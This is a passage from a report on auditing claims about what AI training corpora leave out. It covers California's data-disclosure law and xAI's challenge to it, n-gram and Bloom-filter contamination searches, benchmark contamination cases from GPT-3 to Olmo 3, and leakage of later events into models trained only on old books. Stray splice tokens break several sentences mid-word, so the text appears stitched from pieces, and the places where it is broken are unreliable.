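Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, an independent comparison of how much companies disclose, also found in December 2025 that the composition of training data was among the most opaque aspects of AI systems (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). Neither law had produced much by then, but the grades since August suggest that the laws have increased the number of documents more than the detail in them.

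### xAI's challenge to the California law

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued at the end of December 2025 to have the California law struck down. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out the company's three arguments: the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment; the law takes its property by forcing it to give up trade secrets; and the law is too vague.

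In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case went on. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than other speech, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

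The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but the court's reasoning could affect other disclosure laws too. If the judges apply strict scrutiny, the First Amendment test that xAI wants, California would have to prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Few disclosure laws would be safe under that test. A future law that required developers to publish a leakage rate would be more demanding than AB 2013 and so more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The ruling would not affect a contract between a developer and an auditor, since the developer agrees to it.

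### Trade secrets and missing reasons

Developers have a serious argument for keeping summaries short. Choosing and cleaning data is expensive, and a rival who knew the method could copy it. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to competitors what data to collect. California's lawyers replied that the company had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

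Legislators accepted part of the argument from the beginning. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that the legislature replaced the "description of each dataset" required by an earlier draft of AB 2013 with a looser "high-level summary". The firm doubts that one collective description of all the datasets is enough, because a list of sources may not show who supplied which dataset. The Commission made a similar compromise by not requiring providers to disclose the exact mix of their data.

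Will Orr thinks this dispute about detail misses something, because even a complete list of a dataset's contents would reveal little about why they are there. People build datasets through trial and error and improvised decisions, then write documentation that presents the work as a tidy sequence. The reader never learns that those decisions could have been different. Orr gives the example of web crawlers. Nobody outside the large companies knows how their crawlers choose which pages to collect, though research has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites.

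The objection seems strongest for questions of fairness, where people who want to contest a decision need to know the reason for it. An exclusion claim, however, is true or false regardless of anyone's reasons. If an auditor could label every document in the kept set without error, the history of the filter would not matter.

An auditor can't check every one of a billion documents, so the engineers' reasons for their filtering decisions are a useful guide to where human-related content might have leaked through. For example, the engineers might have raised the score at which the filter removes a document because it was deleting too many physics papers, or let one trusted source skip the filter to meet a deadline. The published summary would be the same in either case, but an auditor who had seen the engineers' notes would know which documents to sample first. The notes would be embarrassing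 to publish, so they are probably best read under a confidentiality agreement.

The trade-secret argument is also weaker for an exclusion claim than for a list of sources. A rival would learn a good deal from a list of the websites a developer considers worth crawling, but almost nothing from an estimate that 3 documents in a million are about people. The filter's threshold and the counts at each step are somewhat more revealing, so a developer could reasonably share those only with the auditor and publish the leakage rate.

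### The fields an exclusion claim needs

None of the standard forms or legal summaries has a dedicated field for how much of the content meant to be excluded remains in the corpus. A developer who wanted others to test its claim would have to add an estimate of that amount and a record of how it selected the data it kept.

The developer in the earlier example started with 4 billion documents and kept 1 billion. The developer might record that a word list removed 1.9 billion and that version 2.3 of a classifier, with a threshold of 0.2, removed another 1.1 billion. An auditor can check that these figures add up and that the kept set has 1 billion documents. Counts for each source are even more useful. If the classifier removed 30% of the documents from every source but one, and none from that one, someone probably forgot to run it there.

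The test results should include the number of documents in the test and how the developer chose them. A recall of 100% on 200 obituaries is little evidence that the filter can recognise a persuasive chemistry lesson. The developer should also report the leakage rate with an uncertainty interval, because the rate is estimated from a sample, and finding no leaks in 100,000 documents is stronger evidence of a low rate than finding none in 100.

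The record also has to stay up to date. Under the European rules, a provider who continues training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference. A model could therefore learn from several months of users' conversations before the summary had to mention them. To support an exclusion claim, the developer should add each new dataset to the record before training on it.

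The table lists each field and the nearest place for it in the existing standards. A developer can put figures that have no place of their own in the European template's optional boxes for additional comments.

| Field | What the developer should record | Nearest existing place |
|---|---|---|
| Filter version and threshold | The exact word lists, rules and classifier, the score at which the filter removes a document, and any sources that skipped it | CycloneDX can list the filter as a component with a version number. The threshold would have to go in free text on preprocessing, in a datasheet, Croissant or SPDX. California requires only the fact and purpose of cleaning |
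| Counts removed at each step | Documents and tokens before and after every step, for each source | The before-and-after comparison in a Data Card. SPDX has a field for the size of a dataset, so a developer could describe the pool and the kept set separately. Neither law requires these counts |
| Test results | Recall and precision, with the size and origin of the test set | The performance figures in a CycloneDX model card, if the developer makes one for the filter. Neither law requires them |
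| Estimated leakage rate with its interval | The definition, unit and tolerance, the number of documents sampled, the number found to be leakage, and the resulting range | No dedicated field. The closest are free-text entries on errors or noise in a datasheet or SPDX |
| Later training data | Every dataset used after the first stage, including human ratings, users' conversations and the data behind any teacher model | SPDX and CycloneDX can link a model to its datasets. Both laws cover fine-tuning, and the European template has separate entries for user data, synthetic data and human feedback |

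## What benchmark contamination shows about developers' knowledge of their data

A developer can fill in those fields truthfully only if it knows what its corpus contains. The best evidence on how well developers know this comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions researchers use to compare models. Developers try to keep these questions out of the corpus because a model trained on them can score well from memory. Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the corpus despite those efforts.

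The claim that a corpus excludes a benchmark is a small exclusion claim, and it should be easy to get right because the developer has an exact copy of every question it wants to remove, which nobody has for human-related content. Researchers have been checking the results since at least 2020, so there is a long record of what went wrong.

### How an overlap search works

The usual way to detect contamination is to search for passages that appear in both a test question and a training document. Software first normalises both texts, typically by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, so that minor differences in formatting don't prevent a match. It then splits each text into overlapping runs of n words, called n-grams. For example, "Maria has 3 apples, and buys 4 more" has eight words, so it yields four five-word runs, starting with "maria has 3 apples and" and "has 3 apples and buys".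 A text of L words yields L − n + 1 runs.

Next, the software looks up each run in an index, which lists the documents where that run occurs, much as a book's index lists pages. A developer who only wants to remove benchmarks can index the benchmarks, which are tiny, and check every training document against that index. Indexing the corpus itself takes far more storage, but anyone with access to the index can then search for any phrase, including one the developer never thought of.

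The last step is to apply a threshold, which sets how much overlap counts as contamination. For OpenAI's model GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, flagged a test question if it shared a single run of 13 words with the training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, use a graded rule. They cut each question into strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word, and calculate

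η = (strings found in the corpus) / (strings in the question)

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between.

Searching for short runs catches more contamination but also produces more accidental matches. Xu and colleagues found that the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a web page of unrelated sentences that happened to include it. To avoid such matches, *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, lengthened the runs for questions from 5 tokens to 8 and gave rare runs more weight than common ones. The software behind *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a large translated corpus, removes a document only if the matching run occurs fewer than 10 times in the corpus, presumably because a more frequent run is a stock phrase.

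Long runs are easy to break. If someone changes "apples" to "pears" in the sentence about Maria, none of its four 5-word runs matches the original. Changing every thirteenth word would hide a text of any length from a search for 13-word runs, although a reader would still recognise it at once.

Developers have not agreed on settings for overlap searches. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine well-known model releases and found run lengths from 10 to 20. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that two of the best-known early searches, for GPT-3 and for the web corpus C4, used different run lengths and normalised the text differently, so their results are not directly comparable. An auditor therefore learns little from a developer's report of no overlap unless the developer also gives the settings.

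### Searching a whole corpus

Indexing an entire corpus used to take a lot of storage. According to Xu and colleagues, the largest earlier effort was *What's In My Big Data?*, in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a commercial search engine to index 35 terabytes of text. The index was about twice the size of the text. Another tool, infini-gram, indexed 12 terabytes, with an index six times the size of the text.

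Infini-gram uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so software can find them about as easily as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The drawback is the list's size, since it has an entry for every position in the corpus.

Infini-gram mini replaces this with an FM-index, which biologists use to search genomes. It stores only every 32nd entry of the list, along with a compressed and rearranged copy of the text from which software can work out the missing entries. The index is 44% of the size of the text, and someone who has it can reconstruct the documents from it alone. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one large machine, and estimate that 75 such machines could have done it in 19 hours. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl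 would take about 1,200 machine-days, which is well within the means of a company that can afford to train a large model.

With such an index of the kept set, an auditor could count the occurrences of a short phrase in less than half a second. Searching for "my late husband" might immediately disprove a strict exclusion claim. If the search finds nothing, the auditor learns only that this exact phrase is absent. The search is sensitive to capital letters and small differences in wording, so the auditor would have to try "My late husband" separately.

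A developer may not want to give outsiders an index from which they could rebuild its corpus. In 2023, Marc Marone and Benjamin Van Durme proposed an alternative called Data Portraits. The developer publishes a compact record that lets anyone test whether a given string was in the training data. The record is a Bloom filter, a row of m bits that all start at 0. For each string in the corpus, k different functions each turn the string into a position in the row, and the software sets the bits at those positions to 1.

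To test a string, an outsider runs the same functions and looks at the same positions. If any of those bits is 0, nobody added that string. If they are all 1, the string is probably in the corpus, but other strings may have set those bits by coincidence. After the developer has added n strings, the probability of such a false positive is about

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Suppose the developer adds 1 billion strings to a filter of 10 billion bits (1.25 gigabytes) and uses 7 functions. Then kn/m is 0.7 and p is about 0.503^7, or 0.8%. With twice as many bits and 14 functions, p falls to about 1 in 15,000. False positives matter less for long passages, because all ten strings in a passage with ten separate strings would have to match by coincidence.

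The one-sidedness of a Bloom filter suits an exclusion claim quite well. An outsider who tests a sentence from a famous memoir and gets a 0 knows that the developer did not add that exact string. However, the filter cannot list its contents or show the document around a match, and it can only match strings that are cut the same way as the originals. The outsider also has to trust that the developer built the filter from the whole corpus, since a filter that left out one dataset would look normal.

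### The record from 2020 to 2025

The earliest well-documented failure is GPT-3's. Brown and colleagues tried to remove every overlap between the training data and the benchmarks they planned to use, but a bug left some of the detected overlaps in place. By the time they discovered this, retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they measured the effect by comparing the model's score on each full benchmark with its score on the questions that shared no 13-word run with the training data.

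For a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the questions, yet most scores hardly changed when Brown and colleagues left those questions out. Many of the matches were harmless. Over 90% of the questions in three reading tests matched, but in every case that Brown and colleagues inspected, the corpus contained only the passage, not the question or its answer. Other matches were actual test questions, including 132 puzzles from the Winograd pronoun test. The corpus also contained nearly all of the Children's Book Test and four benchmarks made from Wikipedia, so Brown and colleagues didn't report results on those five.

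This case is useful because the developer was trying to exclude the material and had the exact text of all of it. The removal failed even though the search worked, and anyone who read only the plan for the filter would have thought the corpus was clean.

In 2021 researchers began to check corpora that others had built. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a cleaned web corpus of 365 million documents, and found some benchmark test examples in it. C4's creators had published the scripts for building the corpus but not the corpus itself, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues describe their study as some of the first documentation of a dataset this large. Developers had therefore been training models on C4 before anyone had described its contents in much detail.

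Later work showed that even a perfect text search can miss contamination. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues trained models on reworded test questions. According to *Excess Separability*, n-gram searches missed these questions, but training on them still raised the models' scores.

Training on translated test questions can also raise a model's score. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), Yao, Zhuang and colleagues translated three English benchmarks into seven languages, trained two models on the translations, and tested the models in English. Meta's Llama 3 8B originally scored 63.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It scored 80.6% after training on the Spanish version and 98.0% after training on the original English. The effect varied a good deal. On a science test called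 ARC Challenge, training on the Korean version lowered the same model's score from 60.8% to 46.2%, perhaps because the translation was poor.

Yao and colleagues deliberately trained the models on the translated questions until they had memorised them, so the experiment doesn't show how often such translations get into real corpora. It does show that an English-only filter can miss content that a model can use in English. An English word list for human-related content could miss a Spanish diary in the same way.

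By 2024 the risks of contamination were well known, but few developers published figures on train-test overlap. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined the main model of each of 30 developers. Four developers had released their training data, five had published their method and results, and the other 21 had done neither adequately. The standard was low, since the study checked only whether a developer reported something meaningful, not how good its search was.

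They also describe how OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and said that those problems had not contaminated the training data. Someone outside the company then found that the model solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but that would not easily explain a drop from 100% to zero. Outsiders found the discrepancy only because contest problems have dates. Without such a clue or access to the data, they would have needed a membership test on the trained model. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) found their own membership test unreliable or inconclusive on all five frontier models they tried.

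In 2025 Xu and colleagues searched several public corpora for 24 benchmarks and found substantial contamination in 12 of the benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus that many researchers use, 27.7% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions were contaminated, as were 40.1% of the passages sampled from SQuAD, a reading test. For about 83% of the contaminated entries in that corpus, the correct answer appeared with the question in exactly the benchmark's format.

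Benchmarks also spread after publication, because blogs and research papers quote them and quiz sites copy them. Xu and colleagues sampled questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that 0.2% were dirty in DCLM-baseline, whose pages go up to 2022. In a crawl from January 2025, 5.5% were dirty. A developer who has checked one crawl can't assume that the next one is equally clean.

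### Measurements from 2026

More recent results show that the problem persists despite better tools. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and found that frontier models had seen some of its problems in training. In earlier overlap searches, Xu and colleagues had found only 1 of 500 SWE-bench problems in each of two web crawls from early 2025, and none in two older corpora. The problems come from public code repositories, which developers also download directly, so a search of web pages alone could easily miss them.

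Several developers and researchers have counted how many training documents overlap with benchmarks. *FLUX* (2026) describes a web corpus of about 62 million documents, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests training documents that language models wrote by rephrasing web pages. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a search of 630 million DCLM documents for 12 benchmarks, done without relying on the curators' own checks.

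| Source | Documents searched | What counted as a match | Documents flagged per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FLUX* | About 62 million web documents | Exact or nearly exact overlap above a set score | 0.4 |
| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* | 10.5 million machine-written documents, from the worst combination of prompt and model | One shared run of 10 | 57 |
| *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* | 630 million web documents | One shared run of 13 words | 130 |

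These rates come from different benchmarks and thresholds, so they do not show that one corpus is cleaner than another. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* calls its rate negligible, and for benchmark scores that may well be right. But if the flagged documents were human-related content and the tolerance were 1 in 100,000, the same rate would be 57 times the tolerance.

The search flagged 243 documents in FLUX, or about 4 in a million. After removing them, its developers described the input to their models as "contamination-free". The search supports only the narrower claim that no remaining document overlapped closely with the benchmarks on the list. The developers of K2-Horizon were more careful and wrote that their search would not find a paraphrased or translated question. They also disclosed that their figures left out two parts of the training data, including the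 reasoning examples for a later stage of training, because the removal there had not finished.

Spiesberger and colleagues did the most thorough search of this kind, using Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all of its training data. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining data and everything from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They looked for "semantic duplicates", which they define as training examples that would teach a model to solve a test question even if the wording is completely different.

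They first used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. This took about two days on eight high-end graphics processors. They then compared the embeddings to find the training examples closest to each test question, and used a second language model to judge whether each example was a duplicate. A stronger model checked the pairs that the second model had accepted.

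By this measure, the data contained at least one duplicate of every question in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python exercises, and of 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and the corpus contained such a function in another programming language.

The figures depend on the judges' reliability. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, if its mistakes were independent, 100 unrelated examples would produce at least one false duplicate for nearly every question (1 − 0.945^100 is about 99.7%). The Codeforces result therefore relies heavily on the second check. The MBPP result looks safer because about 40% of the closest matches counted as duplicates, far more than such errors could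 explain.

The definition of a duplicate is also broad. In 63% of the Codeforces duplicates, the training example posed a different problem that needed the same algorithm. Developers could reasonably reply that training is meant to teach useful algorithms, which they never promised to remove. Spiesberger and colleagues also found some plainer cases, including a few questions in other languages, which made up 1% to 2% of the duplicates they classified.

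They then tested developers' published removal methods on the duplicates they had found. No single method caught more than 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates. Together, the methods caught 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Nearly all of these methods look for matching text, so they could hardly have caught many more.

Olmo 3's developers report its score on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of those puzzles in the data for the last stage of training. That dataset has only 169,000 prompts and takes up less than half a gigabyte. A search for 13-word runs should catch an exact copy, so somebody probably applied the search incorrectly to this dataset. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think training on the test puzzles probably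 caused the increase. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

### What follows for a claim about people

These cases make it unreasonable to accept an exclusion claim just because a competent developer says it filtered the corpus. The Olmo and GPT-3 teams both wanted to remove particular strings, had copies of them, and still trained on some. A bug or an unsearched dataset could leave human-related content in a corpus just as easily, however well the filter recognised people.

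Human-related content is also harder to track because no list of it exists. A developer can search for the 1,000 puzzles in ZebraLogic, but not for every sentence someone might write about jealousy. Like a paraphrased test question, each such sentence is text the filter has no copy of. A developer would therefore need classifiers that recognise the content by its meaning. Their recall would have to be measured separately, because the 6.5% that text-matching methods achieved on semantic duplicates is not an estimate of how well such classifiers could do.

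The comparison has limits. Writing about people is in one respect easier to find than test questions, because a developer has plenty of examples to train a classifier on. A large failure to remove it would also be easier to notice. If 2% of the kept set were human-related, an auditor would expect to find about 20 such documents in a random sample of 1,000. Contamination at FLUX's rate would almost never appear in such a sample.

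Some researchers reply that much of the overlap does no harm. *MultiSynt/MT* cites a 2024 study by Aaditya Singh and colleagues, *Evaluation Data Contamination in LLMs*, for the point that the measured effect of contamination depends on the benchmark, the model and the detection method. The GPT-3 results fit this, since most scores barely changed. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* describes new models trained after every document that matched a benchmark was removed, and concludes that contamination did not explain its reported improvement.

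This is a good reply to the claim that benchmark scores are worthless. It also weakens the inference a little, because some of the recorded overlaps were background passages or accidents rather than failures to remove a test question. But an exclusion claim is about what the corpus contains. Olmo 3's data contained half of ZebraLogic, so such a claim would have been false even if the score had not changed.

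The effect of a small amount of contamination also seems to depend on how concentrated it is. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including 500 rewritten versions of 125 murder mysteries from a reasoning benchmark, only four per mystery. By the end of training, the models scored about 10 to 11 percentage points higher than uncontaminated ones on other mysteries from the same benchmark, though for Olmo 3 part of the gap arose because the uncontaminated model got worse during training. Since the rewritten mysteries made up 5% of the data, the experiment cannot justify any particular tolerance near 1 in 100,000. But it suggests that a cluster of similar documents can have a larger effect than its size implies, so an auditor should ask about leakage in each dataset as well as in the whole corpus.

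Another reply is that developers had little reason to look for contamination. It usually raises a model's score, and a developer who searches thoroughly may have to publish a lower one. This probably explains much of the silence that Zhang and colleagues found, so their count of 21 developers is better evidence of willingness than of ability. A developer who wanted a corpus without human-related content might do much better.

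I would expect the reply to explain less about the developers who did look, though.

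## Corpora that were meant to exclude something and did not

Some corpora were built specifically to exclude something, such as English text without other languages or old books without later writing, so their developers had good reason to check for it. Researchers still found the excluded material in the corpora, or signs of it in the models, and could often work out how it got there. These cases resemble the claim that a corpus contains no human-related content more closely than benchmark contamination does, because nobody has a complete list of French sentences or pages written after 1930 to search for.

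### Other languages in English corpora

The developers of C4, a cleaned web corpus, used a classifier to remove non-English text. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) measured how much non-English text remained in C4 and five other supposedly English corpora, including Wikipedia, a book collection and a news crawl. They ran a language classifier over each line and counted a line as non-English if the classifier labeled it that way with confidence above 0.6. For C4, they checked only the first 50 million documents, about 14% of the corpus.

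Estimates of the non-English text in these English corpora ranged from 300,000 tokens in one to 406 million in another. Web crawls, even C4, had larger shares of it than Wikipedia or the books did. The training data was 0.22% non-English for T5, trained on C4, and 0.78% for RoBERTa, trained on a mixture with more news and other web pages. If the tolerance were 1 token in 100,000, even T5's share would be 220 times the limit.

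Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. In C4, the classifier had wrongly flagged only 4. In Stories, a corpus with a lot of dialogue, it had wrongly flagged 77, mostly short or non-standard English. They did not read lines that the classifier had passed as English, so it is unknown how much foreign text it missed. In the C4 sample, 22 lines contained both English and another language, which is one way foreign text can get past a filter.

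The models seem to have learned something from the leaked text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested them on labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in dozens of languages, and compared each score with the amount of that language in the training data. The rank correlation was 0.67 for the larger RoBERTa model, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. It was only about 0.3 for BERT and 0.13 for T5, probably because their tokenisers replace many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder. For languages in the Latin alphabet alone, T5's correlation rose to 0.31.

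A correlation cannot prove that the leaked text caused the skill. Training the same model again without that text would test this, and Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) did something close to that for translation in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They studied PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that could translate although nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. They searched its training data for passages that contained both English and one of 44 other languages, then used software to compare the meanings of the sentences within each passage. About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation, which amounted to more than 30 million translated pairs.

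Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models with and without the translations, which made up 0.5% of the training examples. They scored the models on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, removing the translations cut the score of a 1-billion-parameter model from 12.5 to 5.1. The score of an 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 24.0 to 22.2.

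In the last version of the experiment, Briakou and colleagues replaced everything their software had identified as non-English. The larger model still scored 17.3 on the same four languages. They suggest that it learned from foreign text the software had missed, or from resemblances between languages that share an alphabet. An auditor who found that a supposedly people-free model could predict human behaviour would similarly not know whether the filter had missed some human-related content or the model had inferred a good deal from material the definition allowed.

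### Old books that described later events

Historians and forecasters want models with no information from after a certain date, because a model cannot truly predict events whose outcomes were in its training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. To catch later material, they built a classifier that searched for anachronistic runs of words and removed whole documents.

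A user asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he signed. The reply named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, two with the wrong year. Roosevelt took office in 1933, so no genuine text from before 1931 could have supplied the answer. The post attributes this knowledge to an earlier, smaller version in one place and to the released model in another. It also says the released model can produce some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

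In the same post, Levine and colleagues describe models of this kind as "contamination-free by construction", referring to contamination by test questions. Their example was a test of whether talkie could learn to write programs in Python, a modern programming language. The claim may well hold for Python, since a stray history of the New Deal would not contain Python code, but it depends on a date limit that had failed.

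Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, call training only on period text the one method "guaranteed to be free of anachronism". Their own example was GPT-1914, a small model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914, but they describe no search of those books for later material. They also found that anachronisms are hard to recognise. Three experts judged whether answers written by other models were plausible for a writer in 1914. The experts agreed 79.4% of the time (a kappa of only 0.554) and often had to do research before they could decide.

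Levine and colleagues identify three ways for later text to enter such a corpus. A modern document may carry the wrong date, an old book may come with a modern introduction or footnotes, and the software that turns page images into text may add modern facts that are not on the page. Newer transcription programs built on AI models tend to add such facts, but they are more accurate than older programs, which make so many mistakes that a model trained on their output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. A developer who wants a capable model therefore has a reason to choose the newer software, even though it makes the exclusion claim less likely to be true.

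Later training added more modern influence. Levine and colleagues first used examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works to train talkie to hold conversations. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score its answers, and trained it further on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this feedback inevitably shaped talkie's behaviour. After the scoring stage, the smaller version of talkie answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

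In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from its 54 billion tokens of text, and built its tokeniser from the same corpus. For later training, they limited each answer to words from a single old passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude still wrote the first 1,000 questions, though human annotators checked them for modern knowledge.

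TypewriterLM nevertheless stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an early version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues searched the corpus and found a likely source for each answer. One was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, and the other was a volume of the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. About 98% of the corpus came from a Harvard Library collection whose catalogue gives a single main date for each item. For a book this is the year of printing, but for a journal it can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s or later could have an eighteenth-century date in the catalogue.

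Luo and colleagues call these volumes only "potential" sources, and they did not retrain the model without them. They could not trace a third leaked answer, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. Even so, the catalogue error is a convincing explanation, and it would affect far more than two volumes.

### What the event-recall test misses

To measure leakage across several of these historical models, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They first measured how improbable each model found a short description of each event, in bits per byte:

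bits per byte = −ln(probability of the text) / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

A higher figure means the text is less predictable to the model. Before its later training, talkie averaged 1.14 for events before the cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. This suggests that most later events are unfamiliar to the model. It cannot rule out leakage, because a few leaked events would hardly change an average over a thousand events.

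Luo and colleagues therefore added a recall test. Each question describes an event and asks the model to explain it and name the year. They dropped the descriptions that contained a year, then had a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answer the remaining 2,148 questions. They kept the 1,744 that it answered correctly and put them to the historical models. Gemini then judged each answer by a strict criterion, which requires the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question, and a relaxed one, which requires only the extra information.

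A correct answer about an event before the cutoff shows that the model learned some history, while one about a later event counts as leakage. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie before later training | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
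| talkie after later training | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM before later training | 1913 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM after later training (287,860 examples) | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM after later training (1,030 examples) | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
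| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The strict criterion finds no leakage in talkie, although talkie can name Roosevelt's laws. One reason the criterion misses this leakage is that a model can name an event but give the wrong year, as talkie did with two of those laws. The relaxed criterion finds leakage for about 9 of the 1,025 later events.

Results also vary between runs. In an earlier run of the test, talkie dated the New Deal to 1933 and gave some details about it. In the run that Luo and colleagues report, none of its answers about later events met the strict criterion. An auditor should therefore ask each question many times and investigate any correct answer.

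The biggest problem is that these models fail most questions about periods their corpora cover well. TimeCapsuleLLM, which has the best leakage score in the table, also performs worst on history questions. Luo and colleagues note that a model from the same project, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Its corpus plainly contained some modern text, which questions about historical events would not have revealed.

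As a rough correction, suppose that TypewriterLM recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 20.3% of the time by the relaxed criterion. A leakage score of 0.6% would then mean that the corpus covers about 3% (0.6 / 20.3) of the later events. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in only a few documents and is harder to recall, or lower, if some correct answers were lucky guesses.

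A model can score above chance on questions about things absent from its training data, so an audit needs a better baseline than chance. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. They measured how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one; random guessing would score 0.50. A model whose training data ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, apparently because its guesses happened to follow broad differences between periods. They therefore compared each model with others that could not know the answer. To test a claim that a corpus contains nothing about people, the comparison could be a model of the same size trained only on data generated by a simple program.

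The test also covers only facts. Luo and colleagues point out that social values from after 1913 could have leaked into TypewriterLM without any event to reveal them. This limitation is serious for an audit of human-related content, because most of what a model could learn about people from a novel has no date or name attached.

### Labels that do not match the text

Developers often filter by a label that describes something other than the text, and TypewriterLM's catalogue error is one example. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues studied the cutoff dates that developers report for ordinary language models. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and found which month's versions each model predicted best. They call that month the model's effective cutoff.

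The developers of the RedPajama models included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in the training corpus, but the models predicted the 2019 versions best. Cheng and colleagues searched the corpus and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Recent web crawls contain many old copies, and the software that removes duplicates missed them because they differed slightly. Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the corpus of OLMo 2, another open model. The US central bank statements and minutes in that corpus stop in November 2022, a year before its documented cutoff.

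RefinedWeb, a corpus made from Common Crawl, leaves out every page from wikipedia.org so that developers can add a clean copy of Wikipedia later. But many websites republish Wikipedia articles, and Cheng and colleagues found such copies in RefinedWeb. A model trained only on RefinedWeb still predicted Wikipedia versions from around January 2020 better than other versions. Blocking a website therefore removes only the copies on that website. A developer who blocked every social network would still collect news articles and forum threads that quote posts from those networks.

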